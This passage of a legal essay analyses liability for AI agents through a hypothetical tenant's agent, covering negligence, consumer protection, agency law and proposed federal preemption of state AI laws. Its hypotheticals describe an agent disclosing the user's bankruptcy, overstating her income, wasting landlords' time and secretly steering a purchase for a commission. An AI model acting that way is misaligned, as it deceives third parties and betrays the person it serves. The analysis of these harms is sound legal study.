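In lie detector cases, employers' instructions to their software will probably replace vendors' advertising as the main evidence. This prediction could be wrong if the First Circuit decides in Saint Cyr's appeal that software scoring an interview is not a lie detector test, regardless of what the employer wanted from it.

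### Harms that match no device or role

Nadia's agent could harm people in ways that none of the terms in the table describes:

- It tells the landlord that she once went bankrupt. Nobody intercepted anything, since she had given the agent that information.
- It overstates her income, and the landlord turns away another tenant because of it.
- It schedules ten apartment viewings and cancels nine, wasting nine landlords' afternoons.
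- It chooses the battery shop because the shop pays the vendor a commission.

Plaintiffs in such cases will mostly have to rely on negligence and consumer-protection law. Consumer-protection law works best against a vendor that has made specific claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software for summarizing patients' records made things up less than once in 100,000 times. ZwillGen reports that the attorney general found this figure probably inaccurate. Officials and customers can likewise check an error rate that a vendor advertises for its agent.

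It offers less protection when the vendor promises nothing or the landlord never saw the advertising. Negligence does not require a promise, but the landlords' losses are financial, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat their claims. Nadia would also have difficulty claiming negligence, because her embarrassment over the bankruptcy involves no physical injury.

The hidden commission is a clearer gap in the law. A human agent who took one would normally have to hand it over, because legal agents owe loyalty to the people they represent. UETA, the model law on electronic contracts, treats the software as a tool, so the software owes Nadia no such duty. She would have to show that the vendor itself was her legal agent, or that hiding the commission was deceptive. The second argument is easier, and it relies on an older law that covers this new problem reasonably well.

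### Whether existing law is enough

Attorneys general have tended to say that the laws they already enforce apply to AI. Massachusetts published an advisory saying so in April 2024, and ZwillGen reports that California's guidance applies the state's Unfair Competition Law to what companies say about their AI systems' abilities and privacy practices. The Federal Trade Commission took the same position in 2024 in Operation AI Comply, a group of cases about deceptive claims. In a 2024 RAND report on large-scale damage from AI, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues concluded that ordinary tort law already exposes careless developers to substantial liability, although they found much uncertainty about how courts would apply it.

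In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), law professor Noam Kolt doubts that existing tools are sufficient. He uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe the problem. A person who delegates a task knows less than the agent doing it, has to leave it some discretion, and cannot be sure of its loyalty. The usual remedies are to pay the agent for good results, monitor it, and punish misconduct. Kolt argues that these may not work for software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure so that outsiders can see what agents are doing and hold someone liable.

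Gabriel Weil, another law professor, focuses on catastrophic harm in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To win in negligence, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, but some failures of advanced AI may have no known precaution. A lawsuit is also useless after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes strict liability, along with punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster.

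The attorneys general seem to want new laws as well. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that 36 of them wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. They can hold both views consistently, since a law may cover a harm without preventing it.

Existing law works fairly well for Nadia's three errands, apart from the mistaken purchase, which she simply has to pay for. Kolt's objection is strongest when nobody knows whose agent acted. Suppose a landlord gets a false or abusive call from an agent that does not identify itself. He may have a good claim but no way to find out whom to sue. Perplexity's Assistant did not identify itself to websites either. The TCPA and its rules require a call in an artificial voice to state who is responsible for it, but that does not help a landlord trace a caller who ignores the requirement, and it does not cover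 agents that browse websites. A judge could hardly read a general registration system into any of the statutes in the table, so legislators would have to create one.

### What Congress might override

Nadia's landlord and the shop would rely mostly on state law, as would an applicant suing over honesty screening. Congress can override state law and has considered doing so for AI since 2025. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws was dropped from a budget bill that June. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November. If Congress overrides only laws that target AI, older statutes will matter more because plaintiffs will have fewer alternatives.

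President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a task force to sue over "State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy. The order neither defines that phrase nor expressly exempts general laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law is unconstitutional or that existing federal law overrides it. The order's example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a federal proposal still targeted that law in July 2026, after Colorado had repealed it. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states have kept passing AI laws.

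Later bills and drafts are more explicit. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would preserve product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, workplaces and consumer privacy, and its override of state laws would expire after three years.

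The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and is narrower. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, dates the Act to July 23. The Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. It expressly preserves general laws and state rules for deployers and users, according to the Trahan office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so it would not affect any of the claims over Nadia's errands. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, also preserves general laws and the common law, according to National Law Review.

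*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over a bill that would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. This bill is harder to judge because the senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which state laws they would leave in place.

An exemption for general laws may also protect less than it appears to. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, writes that experts do not agree on what "generally applicable" means, beyond excluding laws that single out AI. One open question is whether it covers an older law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. CIPA, BIPA and section 19B do not mention AI and should qualify. An AI vendor could still argue that CIPA burdens it disproportionately because it processes millions of conversations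 a month, but the argument is weak, since CIPA treats anyone who secretly records a call the same way. AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming autonomous AI, is much more vulnerable to a broad override because it names AI.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress let states enforce general laws against AI developers and users, but not let them punish developers for what third parties do with their models. A vendor could cite the second recommendation if Nadia used its agent to record calls secretly, but it would not excuse the vendor's own reuse of the transcripts.

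The framework also says that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be "lawful if performed without AI". Section 19B arguably imposes such a burden, because it does not restrict unaided interviewers. If Congress enacted that principle without a firm exemption for general laws, Nadia's firm could use functional equivalence as a defense against the older statute, arguing that its agent was doing an interviewer's job.
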